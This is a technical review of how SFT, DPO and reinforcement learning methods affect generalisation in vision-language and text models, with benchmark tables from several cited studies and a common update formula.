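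InstructBLIP's lower hallucination rate after reinforcement learning is misleading. During training, the model began to write long, repetitive and irrelevant text, and it lost about three quarters of its score on two ordinary benchmarks. GPT-4o's average rating of its answers fell from 1.85 to 1.48 out of 4. The hallucination rate presumably fell because rambling text often contains no clear claim about the missing object.

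### Actual preferences, in text models

None of these experiments used preferences between answers. The best evidence comparing SFT with training on human preferences under a planned shift comes from text models.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. They trained the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. They also tested models that others had tuned to follow instructions, again using human preferences. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each output was better than a reference. In both tasks, RLHF beat SFT on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

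RLHF's advantage in generalization was less consistent. The win rates of SFT and RLHF dropped by similar amounts on news articles and equally on one new set of instructions. RLHF held up much better only on a harder set, where each prompt contained several steps. RLHF also had the human comparisons as extra data, and all these scores measure appeal to GPT-4 rather than accuracy.

When Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of the same post, those from RLHF were much more alike in wording and meaning than those from SFT. RLHF summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike. A VLM with the same tendency might write similar captions for different pictures, which would be a more serious fault than a lack of variety among captions for one picture.

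Karouzos and colleagues compared five preference objectives: DPO, KTO, ORPO (which combines SFT and a preference term in one loss), PPO (the usual algorithm for RLHF) and GRPO. They trained two text models and tested three shifts: from Reddit posts to news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from refusing to help with cybercrime to refusing to help with violence. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries that a judge preferred to the human-written reference.

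| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| SFT, then PPO on Reddit | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO on Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| SFT on a larger model's news summaries | 95.7 | 83.4 | 12.3 |
| The same, then DPO on news | 95.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps that DPO over-specializes and GRPO does not. But DPO, PPO and GRPO all won between 58% and 60% of comparisons on news articles. Their gaps differ because their results on Reddit posts differ, so someone who needs news summaries has little reason to choose one over another.

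Adapting the model to news made a much bigger difference. For each article, the chosen answer was a larger model's summary and the rejected answer was the original human one. Plain SFT on the larger model's summaries, without any preference objective, gave the best result. To check whether the larger model's quality explained the improvement, the researchers had it summarize Reddit posts. DPO on those summaries reached 62.9% on news, compared with 78.5% for DPO on the news summaries, so training on the target domain added about 16 points.

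Some of that success comes from style. The training pairs favour a model's summary over a human one, and the judge then chooses between the same two kinds of summary. About 10% of the adapted model's summaries followed a stock pattern that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human references, and the judge didn't seem to penalize it.

The training objective mattered more in the safety tests. After SFT on a larger model's answers, 95.6% of OLMo-3-7B's responses to prompts about violence were safe. Adding DPO on the same kind of data lowered that share to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. None of the choices made as much difference on the cooking questions as on news, partly because the shift was small.

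These results may not carry over to images. A text model receives the whole problem in a form it can already read, so tuning mostly changes how it uses the information. A VLM has to recognize what is in the picture first, and training can fail to improve that step. Lin, Sang and colleagues got 71% success on familiar cards with plain SFT when the cards were given as text, whereas Chu and colleagues couldn't get past 30% with images, although the models and data also differed.

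Reward models may also handle shifts in data better when the task involves only text. Kirk and colleagues' reward model matched human preferences in 75.8% of Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of news comparisons, a drop of about 4 points. The visual reward models of Li, Wen and colleagues scored about 23 points lower on other datasets, largely because they relied on wording. Relying on wording does less harm in summarization, where the text contains the evidence needed to judge a summary.

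### Separating the possible causes

SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning differ in several ways at once. A common formula for the update to the model's parameters makes the differences easier to see:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[a(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid I,x)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ more probable. The methods differ in where the answers come from ($q$) and how much weight each one gets ($a$).

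| Method | Source of the answers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A fixed dataset | 1 for every answer |
| DPO | A fixed dataset of pairs | Positive for the chosen answer, negative for the rejected one, shrinking as the model learns the pair |
| GRPO | The model being trained | The advantage, which is zero if all answers to a question score the same |

RLHF and GRPO can also penalize the model for moving away from the reference model. In any of these methods, judgments about which answers are good may come from people, another model or a program.

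A model that learns from its own answers gets corrections for mistakes it actually makes. Lu and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL that imitated only its own correct answers to school science and mathematics questions. Across six benchmarks, it averaged 47.6% with 3 billion parameters and 53.2% with 7 billion, compared with 48.1% and 53.1% for GRPO. Imitating a larger model's answers gave 48.5% and 53.9%, so the model's own answers had no advantage. These benchmarks don't change the pictures in a controlled way, though. Hou and colleagues did find a benefit in text. A model learned more from the answers of a version of itself trained with reinforcement learning than from a larger model's answers, and it learned most from a mixture of the two. Sampling from the model itself can't explain DPO's lead over SFT in the matched VLM comparison, because the DPO model trained on a fixed set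 of pairs.

**Contrast with wrong answers.** The chosen answers in that comparison were identical, so the rejected ones are a natural explanation for DPO's lead. But wrong answers can also help without any contrast. To match the total number of answers, Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 wrong ones to the SFT data for the model to imitate. The model's reasoning on other subjects improved, perhaps because many wrong answers contain useful steps. So when adding wrong answers helps, researchers still have to check whether the model gains by avoiding them or just by seeing more reasoning.

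Lu and colleagues have direct evidence that data difficulty affects generalization in VLMs. Hard questions made up 13.5% of their ImageNet data, and even a 5% share lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.7 points compared with none. Building preference pairs can filter out hard questions by accident. In MMPR, which supplied the pairs for the matched comparison, questions that the VLM always or never gets right produce no pairs of a right and a wrong answer. SFT trained on the same questions in that comparison, so difficulty can't explain DPO's lead there, but it could explain part of the difference between a DPO model and an SFT model trained on unfiltered data.

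**Staying near the reference model.** Hard questions also produced the largest updates, so filtering them out may help partly by keeping the model closer to where it started. The number of parameters trained also seems to matter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary SFT scored 49.6% on ImageNet-R when only a small set of added parameters was trained, and 28.4% when the whole model was updated. Explicit penalties for moving away from the reference model have helped less. Lin, Sang and colleagues added two kinds of penalty to SFT, and both helped with new instructions, but less than varied prompts did. The models they trained with reinforcement learning had no such penalty and could still follow new instructions. Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty in RLHF and got worse summaries that were also less varied.

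*VBVR-Pro* (2026) comes closest to testing the source of the reward separately from the training method. It trained models for visual reasoning from the same starting point and on the same data. On unfamiliar tasks, they scored 0.328 with SFT, 0.345 with reinforcement learning on a VLM's scores, and 0.377 with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Switching from SFT to reinforcement learning on a VLM's scores gave about a third of the total gain, and replacing those scores with a check of the answer gave the rest. For visual reasoning, then, an accurate reward seems to matter at least as much as reinforcement learning itself.

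In text, human preferences can clearly add something even without reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues had the SFT model write 16 summaries and used the reward model, trained on human choices, to pick one. This beat both SFT and RLHF on Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-4 was again the judge, so the human choices may have improved the summaries or only made them more appealing. The missing experiment for VLMs would add a third reward to the design of *VBVR-Pro*, from a reward model trained on people's choices about the same questions, and test the result on unfamiliar pictures with labelled answers.
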